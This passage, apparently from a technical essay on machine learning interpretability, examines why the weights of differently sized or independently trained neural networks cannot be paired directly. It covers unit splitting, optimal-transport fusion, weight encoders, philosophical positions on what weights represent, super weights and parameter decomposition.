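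Fixing the units' roles in this way limits what a network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the fixed weights are much larger than the changes training makes, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units stays close to its random starting function and cannot approximate some targets well. Two networks that share large fixed weights F would also have a high cosine similarity even if training had changed them in unrelated ways, because F would make up most of each weight. Comparing what they learned would require subtracting F first.

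## Why networks of different sizes have no weight-to-weight pairing

One-to-one unit matching works only if both networks have the same number of hidden units in each layer. Networks trained for the same task often differ in size, and then some weights in the larger network have no counterpart in the smaller one, whatever order the units are in.

### What direct comparison requires

Two networks can be compared directly only if they have the same layers, corresponding layers have the same width (number of units), and each input and output has the same meaning in both.

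Two networks can have the same number of weights and still have no weight-to-weight pairing. The small network from the first section has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which makes six weights. A network with the same inputs and output but two hidden layers, the first with one unit and the second with two, also has 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 weights. Distance and cosine similarity could be calculated from the two lists of weights, but the third weight leads from input a to a hidden unit in the small network and from one hidden unit to another in the deeper one.

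Networks with identical shapes can also differ in what their inputs and outputs represent. If one network receives (a, b) and the other (b, a), direct comparison pairs weights on a with weights on b. Designers know the order of the inputs, so they can correct this by reordering the weights, but reordering does not help if the inputs measure different things. For example, a colour network that receives 61 reflectance values has no input that corresponds to the "red" input of a network that receives red, green and blue.

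Comparing weights directly therefore requires networks of the same shape, but that isn't enough, because their hidden units can still differ in order and scale. Comparing activations doesn't require equal shape, and Laakso and Cottrell did so across hidden layers of different sizes.

### Splitting a hidden unit

Networks of different widths can compute exactly the same function. The second hidden unit of the small network has the fan-in (0, 1) and the outgoing weight −3. Replace it with two copies that have the same fan-in and outgoing weights of −1 and −2. The output is

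$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b),$$

which is what the small network computes. For a = 3 and b = 1, both networks output 3. But the split network has nine weights, (2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, −2), and the original has six.

An obvious remedy is to pad the shorter list with zeros. One can do this without changing the function by giving the small network a blank hidden unit, with all its weights set to zero. The result depends on where the blank unit goes:

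| Where the zeros go | Padded weights | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank unit first | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, −3) | 3.87 | 0.45 |
| Blank unit second | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, −3) | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| Blank unit third | (2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, −3, 0) | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| Three zeros at the end of the list | (2, 0, 0, 1, 1, −3, 0, 0, 0) | 4.80 | 0.15 |

The two networks compute the same function, but their cosine similarity ranges from 0.15 to 0.89 depending on how the weights and zeros are arranged, and nothing in either network determines which arrangement is right. Even the best arrangement reaches only 0.89, because the original has a single weight of −3 where the split network has −1 and −2.

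### One function, infinitely many wider versions

The outgoing weights of the two copies only have to add up to −3, so they could be −1 and −2, or 997 and −1,000. These two versions of the split network are more than 1,400 apart in weight space, although they have the same width and compute the same function. With ReLU, the copies don't need identical fan-ins. Fan-ins of (0, 1) and (0, 10) with outgoing weights of −1 and −0.2 also work, because multiplying a copy's fan-in by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged. A blank unit can have any fan-in, because its outgoing weight is zero.

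Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that this freedom also affects training. A critical point is a set of weights where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so gradient descent stops there. They showed that each critical point of a network with one hidden layer produces many critical points in a network with one more hidden unit. These points form lines in weight space. The lines can cause plateaus, which are long stretches of training with little progress.

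In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) counted the ways a wider network with one hidden layer can compute the same function as a narrower one. Their count covers reordered units, duplicated units and units whose effects cancel out. It excludes ReLU networks, whose weights can also be rescaled without changing the function.

A function that needs two hidden units has two versions at that width, one for each order of the units. At a width of three it has 12 families of versions, each extending infinitely far in weight space. In six of the families one unit duplicates another, and in the other six one unit has an outgoing weight of zero. According to the general formula, a function that needs four hidden units has 24 versions at a width of four and about 20 million families at a width of ten.

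These families are all connected. Suppose the third unit of a network has an outgoing weight of zero. Its fan-in can then be changed to match unit 1's without affecting the output. Next, unit 1's outgoing weight can be gradually transferred to unit 3, keeping the sum of the two constant. Unit 1 now has an outgoing weight of zero and unit 3 has taken over its role, while the network's function has stayed the same throughout. A few such moves are enough to put the units in any order. In the narrower network no such path exists, and each order is an isolated point. Şimşek and colleagues extended the result to deeper networks, where one extra unit in each hidden layer is enough to connect all the orders.

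### Reducing both networks to a minimal form

In theory, one can undo the splitting before comparing the networks. One can merge two units with the same fan-in by adding their outgoing weights, and remove any unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Repeating these steps turns the split network back into the small one. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, full reduction also requires merging units whose fan-ins are exact opposites and absorbing constant units into the output bias. By Sussmann's theorem, two fully reduced networks of this kind that compute the same function can differ only in the order and signs of their units.

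Şimşek and colleagues found that trained networks can have this structure. They trained 50 networks, each with ten hidden units, on data generated by a network with four. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of one of the original four or had no net effect on the output. Of those with no net effect, 34 had an outgoing weight of zero, and 54 belonged to pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. Reduction would recover the original four units from every network.

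The conditions in this experiment favoured reduction, because a network with four hidden units could fit the data perfectly and training continued until the fit was almost exact. Ordinary training stops much earlier, so units that do similar work usually have fan-ins that are similar but not equal. Even exact copies can become different if training continues. Suppose the correct output for a = 3 and b = 1 is 5, and the split network takes one gradient descent step of size 0.01. The step changes each copy's incoming weights in proportion to its outgoing weight, which is −1 for one copy and −2 for the other, so their fan-ins change from (0, 1) to (−0.12, 0.96) and (−0.24, 0.92). *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) derives general formulas for how splitting changes the gradients and curvature of the loss.

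These two units still count as one if the difference between them is within a chosen tolerance, and different tolerances lead to minimal networks of different widths. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) studies how close a network's weights are to weights that allow an exact reduction, but only for tanh networks with one input and one hidden layer. For deep ReLU networks, no complete list exists of the changes that a reduction would have to undo.

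Even perfectly reducing each network to its minimal form would not be enough for most comparisons. Independently trained networks usually compute different functions, so their minimal forms may have different widths.

### Networks with different depths

When two networks have different numbers of layers, we have to decide which layers correspond before pairing any units. Suppose we add a second hidden layer to the small network, with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each new unit copies one of the existing hidden units. ReLU activations are never negative, so a second ReLU leaves them unchanged. The network's output stays the same, but it now has ten weights.

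Another ten-weight version computes the same function by computing ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) in the first hidden layer and doubling ReLU(a) in the second. The original fan-ins, (2, 0) and (0, 1), are in the first hidden layer of one deeper network and the second hidden layer of the other, so pairing layers by number would find them in only one of the two.

A transformer layer whose output weights are all zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so one can insert such a layer at any depth without changing the model's output. A six-layer model has seven places where this layer could go, and each choice would pair the original six layers differently with the layers of another seven-layer model.

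*On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks* (2021) shows this mismatch in VGG-11 and VGG-13, two image classifiers from the same family. The second convolutional layer has 128 channels and an input of 112 × 112 pixels in VGG-11, but 64 channels and an input of 224 × 224 pixels in VGG-13. Removing VGG-13's extra layers would make the layer counts equal but would make VGG-13 less accurate.

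### Soft matching by optimal transport

If only the widths differ, one can match units in fractions instead of one to one. Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, do this with a method originally developed for moving material between places at the lowest cost. Each of the n units in a layer of network A holds an equal share, 1/n, of one unit of material. Each of the m units in the same layer of network B must receive 1/m. The cost Cᵢⱼ of moving material from unit i to unit j is the distance between their fan-ins or between their activations on a set of inputs. The transport plan T specifies how much to move between each pair:

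$$\min_{T\ge0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_jT_{ij}=\frac1n,\qquad\sum_iT_{ij}=\frac1m.$$

The method works through the network layer by layer. Both networks have the same inputs, so the fan-ins in the first hidden layer have equal lengths. In later layers the lengths differ, so the method first uses the previous layer's plan to convert A's fan-ins to B's layout. It then finds the current layer's plan and replaces A's units with weighted averages that follow B's arrangement. Finally, it averages the converted weights with B's. Singh and Jaggi call this fusion. If the widths are equal, at least one optimal plan pairs the units one to one.

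The method does not recover the exact relation between the small network and its split version. Each original unit holds 1/2, and each unit in the split network must receive 1/3. After the unit with fan-in (2, 0) fills its true counterpart, it has 1/6 left, which must go to the copies of the other unit. One of the optimal plans sends all of it to a single copy, whose converted fan-in becomes (1, 0.5), halfway between the two original units. The converted network has outgoing weights of 1, −1 and −3, and for a = 3 and b = 1 it outputs −0.5 instead of 3. Giving the two copies shares of 1/4 each would make the fan-ins match perfectly, but that requires knowing beforehand that they are copies. Singh and Jaggi give every unit the same share and leave other choices to future work.

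They tested the method by fusing wide networks into narrower ones trained on the same task. These are the accuracies on test images, in per cent:

| Networks | Wide network | Narrow network | Fused | Narrow, after further training | Fused, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, 118 and 32 million weights | 91.22 | 90.66 | 86.73 | 90.67 | 90.89 |
| VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, 118 and 3 million weights | 91.22 | 89.38 | 88.40 | 89.64 | 89.85 |
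| Fully connected on MNIST, half the width | 98.11 | 97.84 | 95.49 | 98.04 | 98.19 |

Fusion made the narrow networks less accurate at first. After further training, the fused networks were about 0.2 percentage points more accurate than narrow networks given the same opportunity to train. This gain is useful for building a better small network, but is weak evidence that the two networks' units correspond. The evidence is stronger for two VGG-11 networks of equal width, which had accuracies of 90.3% and 90.5%. Plain averaging of the two gave 17.0% accuracy, while fusion gave 86.0%.

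Fusing networks of different widths works best when their units have known counterparts. Singh and Jaggi removed 90% of the channels from one layer of a VGG-11, which lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 81.5%. Fusing the original network into the reduced one raised accuracy to 89.4% without any training data. Every remaining channel had an exact counterpart in the original, which is not true of independently trained networks.

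Later work made the method more flexible. *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023) applies it to transformers and describes a variant that favours plans with more evenly spread shares, which are faster to compute. Singh and Jaggi's version requires networks with the same number of layers, but the survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024) describes an extension that matches units across different layers. In all these versions, a unit can be matched to a mixture of several units, so one weight may have several partners.

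### Comparing statistics of the weights

Another approach summarises each network's weights in a fixed number of statistics. In *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse* (2024), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues list all of a network's weights from the first layer to the last and cut the list into 32 equal parts. They make a histogram of each part, recording the share of its weights in each of 32 ranges between −5 and 5. This gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers for a network of any size, so one can calculate a distance between any two networks.

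They applied this to 13,000 image networks of many designs, trained on five data sets. They then used simple classifiers to predict the data set, batch size, training algorithm, activation function and rule for drawing the starting weights from the 1,024 numbers alone. Overall, these classifiers did significantly better than ones that used other summaries, such as the average and spread of all the weights. This is plausible because trained weights often retain part of their random starting values, so a histogram can reveal how those values were drawn.

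Histograms do not show which units a weight connects, so networks with the same histograms can compute different functions. If the small network's hidden units had incoming weights (0, 2) and (1, 0) instead of (2, 0) and (0, 1), each layer would have the same histogram, but the output for a = 3 and b = 1 would be 2 − 9 = −7 instead of 3. Histograms can also differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, splitting the second hidden unit leaves the function unchanged but raises the share of incoming weights equal to 1 from a quarter to a third.

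Eilertsen and colleagues give an example of the first error. Two of their networks, both trained to recognise handwritten digits, had similar descriptors, but one classified 99.0% of the test images correctly and the other 19.6%. Similar histograms are therefore better evidence of similar training than of similar functions.

### Training a model on other networks' weights

A model can be trained to take a whole network as input and predict some property of it. Such a model can use more of the information in the weights than a histogram does. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, built one, the Universal Weight Encoder, for networks with different architectures.

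Kozyra and Bronstein's software first analyses a network's code to find which rows and columns of the weight matrices have to be reordered together. They call each such set of positions an interface. A transformer with 85 million weights has 301 interfaces, compared with about 84,000 units, so it is practical for the encoder to relate every interface to every other. The encoder applies the same calculations to each weight and combines the results by averaging over rows and columns. An average does not depend on the order of the units and can be taken over any number of them, so the encoder can process layers of any width.

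To test the encoder, Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 vision transformers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The transformers had 100 different architectures, with two to six layers and 110,000 to 9.1 million weights. Each architecture was trained with all 12 combinations of four amounts of training data and three learning rates (step sizes). The encoder had to predict each network's average loss from its weights, for each of 20 groups of classes and separately for clean, blurred and noisy images, giving 60 numbers per network.

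All the test networks had architectures that the encoder had not seen during training. Kozyra and Bronstein measured how well the predictions ranked the 12 networks of each architecture by average loss, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one:

| Test networks | Universal Weight Encoder | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|
| 7 architectures small enough for every method | 0.80 | 0.55 |
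| 8 larger architectures, after training on smaller ones | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| All 15 architectures, after training on the full range of sizes | 0.78 | 0.70 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.80 means about 90% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.55 means about 77%. The encoder's advantage was smaller in the last comparison, where training covered more architectures. Each result comes from a single training run of the encoder. The encoder also did well on three established tests in which all the networks share one architecture. In two, each network encodes a single image, and the task is to name the image's class. The encoder correctly classified 98.2% of handwritten digits and 85.3% of clothing items, compared with 97.3% and 80.8% for the best earlier methods. In the third, which ranks image classifiers by accuracy, it was slightly behind, with a τ of 0.933 against 0.941.

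The results show that weights contain information about performance that carries over to new sizes, but they do not show which information the encoder uses. The 12 networks of each architecture differed in their amount of training data and learning rate, so recognising these settings could help the encoder considerably in ranking them. Eilertsen and colleagues' histograms also reveal training settings, and the main comparison does not include a method based on simple statistics like these. Kozyra and Bronstein point out that they tested only one family of transformers, one data set and one task. Their software does not accept models with rotary encoding, which excludes many recent language models.

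The encoder predicts a network's performance without matching that network's weights to another's. Reordering hidden units does not change its prediction, but Kozyra and Bronstein did not try to account for duplicated or inactive units. The encoder could therefore make different predictions for a network and its split version, which compute the same function.

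## What a single weight represents

Unit matching can pair a weight of 2 in one network with a weight of 1.9 in another. If a weight's value doesn't represent anything, the closeness of these numbers doesn't show that the networks learned something similar. Philosophers of cognitive science and researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, disagree about whether a weight's value represents anything.

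### Four positions

O'Brien and Opie illustrate representation with a mercury thermometer. The column of mercury gets longer as the temperature rises, so differences in its length correspond to differences in temperature, even though the column has little in common with warmth. One system can represent another in this way if relations within the first mirror relations within the second. In their view, a system computes only if the content of its representations also shapes what the system does next.

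There are four main positions on whether weights have content of this kind, and each has a different consequence for comparing networks:

| Position | What has content | What a comparison would have to pair |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | Each weight by itself | Individual weights |
| Fan-in | All the weights into a unit, taken together | Whole fan-ins |
| Full set | Only the complete configuration of weights | Whole networks |
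| No content | Nothing, because weights only carry out processing | What the weights do, not what they stand for |

Comparing weights directly means assuming the single-weight position. O'Brien and Opie defend the fan-in position. They also count the weights in a fan-in as representations, but only through their relations to one another. Townsend describes long-term knowledge as distributed across the whole network, which is close to the full-set position.

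The philosopher William Ramsey argued in 1997 that explaining a trained neural network does not require treating its weights as representations. A conventional program encodes the commands for separate steps in separate structures. In a trained network, according to Ramsey, no particular weight encodes a particular command, because all the network's know-how is superimposed on all the weights. The weights can be compared to a camera lens, whose shape determines which image forms on the film, though the lens is not a picture of anything.

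### The rescaling argument

ReLU units are a problem for the single-weight position, because rescaling can change the size of a weight by any positive factor without changing the function the network computes. For example, in the small network from the first section, the first hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be 2 and 1, or 20 and 0.1.

Suppose that the content of a weight depends only on its size, and write C(w) for the content of a weight w. Suppose also that rescaling a unit does not change what the network has learned, since the network still responds to every input exactly as before. Then C(2) = C(20), and more generally

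$$C(cw)=C(w)\quad\text{for every } c>0.$$

All positive weights would therefore have the same content, so the size of a weight cannot determine its content.

Rescaling an incoming weight and making the opposite change to the outgoing weight is like switching from metres to centimetres. 2 metres is the same length as 200 centimetres, but the number 200 does not specify a length without a unit. Similarly, if the outgoing weight determines the unit, the incoming weight has no content by itself. This answers a possible defence of the single-weight position, which is that rescaling does change the content of the incoming weight and the change in the outgoing weight makes up for it.

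The argument leaves several other properties of weights as candidates. Rescaling a ReLU unit never changes the sign of a weight, and it never turns a zero into another number. It also preserves the ratios within a fan-in, because it multiplies all the incoming weights by the same factor. The product of the weights along a path from input to output stays the same as well. In a network with two hidden layers, suppose a path has weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and someone rescales its two hidden units by c₁ and c₂. The factors cancel:

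$$(c_1w_1)\left(\frac{c_2}{c_1}\,w_2\right)\left(\frac{1}{c_2}\,w_3\right)=w_1w_2w_3.$$

In a ReLU network without biases, each path whose hidden units are active contributes its input multiplied by the product of the path's weights, and the output is the sum of these contributions. The small network has a path from a with the product 2 × 1 = 2 and a path from b with the product 1 × (−3) = −3. For a = 3 and b = 1, the output is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−3) = 3. As long as both hidden units stay active, raising a by 1 raises the output by 2.

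The sign of a single weight indicates much less about an input's effect on the output than the sign of the whole path between them. The weight from b to the second hidden unit is positive, but the unit's outgoing weight is negative, so raising b lowers the output, the opposite of what the positive weight alone would suggest.

The rescaling argument does not apply to tanh units, because the size of the incoming weight changes the shape of the unit's response. For inputs between −1 and 1, a tanh unit with an incoming weight of 0.1 responds almost in proportion to its input, while one with an incoming weight of 10 behaves more like a switch. No change to the outgoing weight can make up for this difference. However, flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the network's function unchanged. ReLU weights can be rescaled but not flipped in this way. Both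 rescaling and flipping preserve the product of the weights along a path, because the changes to the incoming and outgoing weights cancel.

### Fan-ins that resemble colours

O'Brien and Opie turned to fan-ins after finding no simple relation between one network's weights and another's in their 20 colour-sorting networks. A fan-in is the set of weights on the connections into a hidden unit, and the weighted sum the unit receives is the dot product of the input and the fan-in. Among inputs of the same overall strength, this sum is highest for the input whose pattern of high and low values matches the fan-in's, so O'Brien and Opie describe a fan-in as a filter for inputs with a particular shape.

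In a simplified case with only three wavelengths (short, medium and long), a red card reflects (0.1, 0.2, 0.8) and a blue card reflects (0.7, 0.3, 0.1). If a unit's incoming weights are also (0.1, 0.2, 0.8), its weighted sum is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.69 for the red card and 0.07 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.21 for the blue card. The unit responds more to the red card because its weights match that card's spectrum.

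To look for such shapes, O'Brien and Opie trained networks with three hidden units to sort about 75 spectra into red, green and blue. They plotted each fan-in as a curve across the 61 wavelengths and compared it with the average spectrum of each colour. In the network they present as typical, one fan-in resembled the average red spectrum, another the green and the third the blue. They take this resemblance as evidence that fan-ins represent the colours. Because it also determines how the units respond, they argue in reply to Ramsey that the content of the fan-ins shapes the processing.

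Rescaling does not change the shape of a fan-in, so the rescaling argument does not count against this position. Sign flips are a bigger problem because, if the hidden units have S-shaped activation functions, an equivalent network can have a fan-in that is the red spectrum upside down. A theory based on resemblance therefore has to allow reversed shapes too. The filter is also less selective than it sounds. A white card that reflects (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) would give the "red" unit described above a total of 0.99, more than the red card does, because the white card is brighter.

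More seriously, the resemblance does not seem to be general. O'Brien and Opie published one example, a network with exactly as many hidden units as colours. Townsend used the same collection of spectra but with five colours, and varied the number of hidden units. In two networks with five hidden units, some fan-ins resembled an average spectrum and others did not. With two, three, four or 25 hidden units, he found no clear resemblance, and some fan-ins had quite erratic shapes.

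Townsend's network with three hidden units had the same layout and number of colours as the 20 networks whose weights O'Brien and Opie had correlated. The resemblance O'Brien and Opie reported came from networks trained on an easier task, and there is no evidence that it held in those 20 networks, whose weights were unrelated.

Townsend suggests that the shapes of the average spectra may be spread across several fan-ins in complicated combinations. Suppose r and b are the average red and blue spectra, and two hidden units have the fan-ins r + b and r − b. Neither fan-in looks like r or b, but half the sum of the two units' total inputs is the dot product of the input with r, and half the difference is its dot product with b. If the units respond roughly in proportion to their total inputs, the next layer can compute both dot products.

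A simpler explanation may be that the erratic shapes are left over from the random starting weights. Neighbouring wavelengths usually have similar reflectances, such as 0.40 and 0.41. Adding 5 to one wavelength's weight and subtracting 5 from the other's changes the unit's total by only 5 × 0.40 − 5 × 0.41 = −0.05. Jagged differences like this affect the total so little that training is unlikely to remove them.

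Both studies judged the resemblance by eye and looked at only a few networks, so they do not show how often it occurs. They do show that a network can sort colours well without fan-ins that look like colours. This supports locating content in larger groups of weights, but it doesn't establish that only the full set has content. The full-set position also makes it hard to say that two networks agree about red and differ about blue, because it holds that no part of a network has content of its own.

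### Weights multiplied by activations

A weight affects the next unit only through its product with an activation. A large weight does nothing if the unit that sends the signal is silent, and a small weight can matter a great deal if that unit's activation is large. Shultz and Elman (1993), in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, therefore analysed these products instead of the weights. They adapted a method by Dennis Sanger (1989), who defined a contribution as the product of a weight into an output unit, the activation it multiplies and the sign of the correct output. In Shultz and Elman's networks the target t was either 0.5 or −0.5, so the contribution through the weight from unit j to output unit k for input i was

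$$c_{ijk}=w_{jk}\,a_{ij}\,(2t_{ki}).$$

A positive contribution pushes the output towards the correct answer, and a negative one pushes it away. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change its contribution, because its outgoing weight shrinks by the same factor as its activation grows.

Shultz and Elman trained their networks with cascade-correlation, which adds hidden units one at a time as needed. Independently trained networks can therefore differ in size as well as in weights. They trained three networks on each version of their tasks and summarised the contributions with principal components analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of measurements varies most.

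One task was to decide whether the sum of two numbers was greater than, less than or equal to a third. In all three networks, one of the two main components separated "greater" from "less", with "equal" in the middle, and the other separated "equal" from "unequal". In another task, the network had to give a positive answer when exactly one of two inputs was above 0.5. The three networks reached different solutions and varied somewhat in their number of hidden units, but their contributions fell into the same four clusters, one for each combination of high and low inputs.

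These results reveal less about weights than they appear to, because Shultz and Elman calculated correlations between contributions, and a correlation divides each measurement by its own spread. Making a weight ten times larger makes both its contributions and their spread ten times larger, so the correlation depends on the weight's sign but not its size. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane (1994) pointed out this problem in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks* and repeated the analysis with covariances, which preserve the size of the weights. Their analysis also left out the sign of the correct answer, since a network has no access to it when it computes an output.

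The new analysis gave clearer results, especially for a task in which a network decides which of two interlocking spirals a point lies on. The earlier analysis found symmetries in the networks' contributions but could not show how the networks told the spirals apart. In the new analysis, two of the six components together separated all but 11 of the 97 points on each spiral.

This is modest evidence that different weights can support the same distinctions, since there were only three networks for each task. The method also doesn't compare weights by themselves. It compares contributions, which change with every input and depend on the weights between the inputs and the hidden units only through the hidden activations.

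### Units with more than one role

The meaning of a weight depends on what the two units it connects represent, and in large networks many units do not have a single meaning. A unit that responds to several unrelated features, such as dogs and cars, is called polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so each feature is spread across several units and each unit helps represent several features. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger network with separate features and few connections.

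Suppose unit A responds to dogs and cars, and unit B in the next layer responds to leashes and wheels. A positive weight from A to B could help the network expect a leash near a dog or a wheel on a car. It will also make a dog raise the signal for wheels, which other weights then have to correct. In a simple linear case, the weight is a sum over all pairs of features:

$$w_{BA}=\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}\,p_{Bi}\,q_{Aj}.$$

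Here q is how strongly feature j activates unit A, p is how strongly unit B takes part in representing feature i, and s is the effect that feature j should have on feature i. Suppose every p and q in the example is 1. If dogs should promote leashes by 1 and the other effects are zero, the weight is 1. If dogs should promote leashes by 1 and suppress wheels by 0.5, and cars should promote wheels by 1 and suppress leashes by 0.5, the weight is 1 − 0.5 + 1 − 0.5, which is also 1.

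The same weight value can come from different relations between features. Even if the units of two networks were matched perfectly, equal weights would show that the networks had learned the same relation only if the units at both ends had the same mixture of roles.

### Changing one weight at a time

Changing a weight and observing the result is a more direct way to find out what it does. Kumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it for every pixel produces the whole image. The researchers swept one weight through a range of values while keeping the others fixed.

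One study compared networks that produce nearly the same picture but were made in different ways. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Others learned to reproduce the finished image by gradient descent. In a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, varying certain single weights had effects that are easy to name, such as opening and closing the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, varying a single weight tended to distort several parts of the picture in ways that had no simple description.

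Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another. Networks that each draw a single picture are weak evidence about language models, but the comparison does show that two networks can produce almost the same output while only one has weights whose effects can be named. Whether a single weight can have a clear role therefore depends on how the network was produced as well as on what it computes.

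In 2024, Mengxia Yu and others reported that removing a single "super weight" from a large language model could destroy its ability to generate text. They found such weights by looking for spikes in the activations. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that the weights they had identified in two OLMo models, with about one and seven billion weights, were critical. But a large value is not enough to identify a super weight, because removing the largest weights in two models had no effect on any of the study's three measures of performance. The effect of removing large weights depended on the pattern of extreme activations in each family of models, which makes sense because a weight acts only through the activation it multiplies.

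Removing a super weight changes the output a lot, which shows that the weight is causally important but not that it represents anything. Similarly, removing a fuse silences a radio, but the fuse does not represent any part of the broadcast. To show that a weight represents something, one would have to identify that thing and show that the weight's value depends on it. Even the weight that opens the skull's mouth does not encode the mouth by itself, since drawing the mouth takes many other weights.

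A weight can also have a clear role but little causal importance. If a network has two units that detect wheels, and either is enough to produce the label "car", removing a weight into one of them may not change any label, because the other unit still detects wheels.

The way an experimenter changes a weight also matters, because the same change can have different effects in equivalent networks. The small network outputs 3 for a = 3 and b = 1. Setting the weight on a to zero lowers the output to −3 in both the original network and the version rescaled by 10. Adding 1 to that weight raises the output by 3 in the original but by only 0.3 in the rescaled version, because going from 20 to 21 is a much smaller relative change than going from 2 to 3. Setting a weight to zero is therefore a fairer test across ReLU networks than changing it by a fixed amount.

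### Splitting the weights into components

If single weights are too small to have a meaning and the full set is too large to understand, there may be meaningful parts in between. Parameter decomposition is a method for finding them. It splits a network's list of weights into several lists of the same length, called parameter components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions for these components: they should sum to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible.

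The stochastic method takes its simplest pieces to be rank-one matrices, which respond to one pattern of activations and send one pattern to the next layer. With this restriction, the objective has roughly the following form:

$$\Big\|\theta-\sum_c P_c\Big\|^2+\beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D\Big(f(x;\theta),\,f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_c m_c(x)P_c\big)\Big)\Big]+\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c g_c(x)^p\Big].$$

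θ is the original list of weights, and the P's are the components. The first term measures how far their sum is from θ. A second, small network estimates each component's causal importance g for an input x, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). The method then multiplies each component by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1, so essential components stay at full strength while unnecessary ones shrink at random. The middle term uses a measure of difference, D, to calculate how much this changes the original network's output. The last term penalises the number of components that the method counts as important, and the positive number p sets the exact form of the penalty. The two β's set the balance between the terms.

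Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and data that contains only inputs of the form (t, t) or (t, −t). Its weight matrix splits into two rank-one parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input (1, 1) gives the output (4, 4), which comes entirely from the matrix of 2s. The input (1, −1) gives (2, −2), which comes entirely from the other part, so each input needs only one component. If every weight were its own component, each input would need all four, and the last term of the objective would be four times as large. Treating the whole matrix as one component would also require only one per input, but that matrix combines two separate operations and has rank two, so it fails the simplicity condition.

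The weight of 1 in the top right corner is the sum of 2 from one component and −1 from the other, so its value matches neither component's contribution. If the second component were twice as strong, the weight would be zero, even though both components would still use the connection.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) first introduced the approach as attribution-based parameter decomposition and tested it on three toy models. One had more features than hidden units, another had to perform more calculations than it had units, and the third spread its representations across layers. The paper lists the amount of computation the method needs and its sensitivity to settings among the problems for later work. Work on the stochastic version also focused on toy models.

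*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) extended the approach to a small language model, including its attention layers, which had been difficult for other interpretability methods. It replaced purely random shrinking with an adversarial search for the combination of changes that does the most damage. Suppose that, for some input, 50 components each add 1 to an output and another 50 each subtract 1. Removing all 100 doesn't change the output, so they might seem unnecessary. Shrinking them at random typically changes it by about 3, but removing only the 50 that add changes it by 50. The adversarial search is designed to find combinations like the last one.

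The researchers traced how the model processed some prompts and found that adversarial testing was important for identifying the components it really used. They think this casts some doubt on subnetworks found with less demanding tests. It is also a reason for caution about the earlier decompositions, since the stochastic method lacked this protection, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes.

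Parameter decomposition provides larger parts to compare between networks, but it does not show which parts correspond. Reordering a network's hidden units reorders its components in the same way, so one would still have to match the units, or match the components by what they do.

### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network to have weights that are easier to interpret, instead of looking for meaningful parts in an ordinary network. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one feature over many units.

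The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a string of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do it when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training data. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

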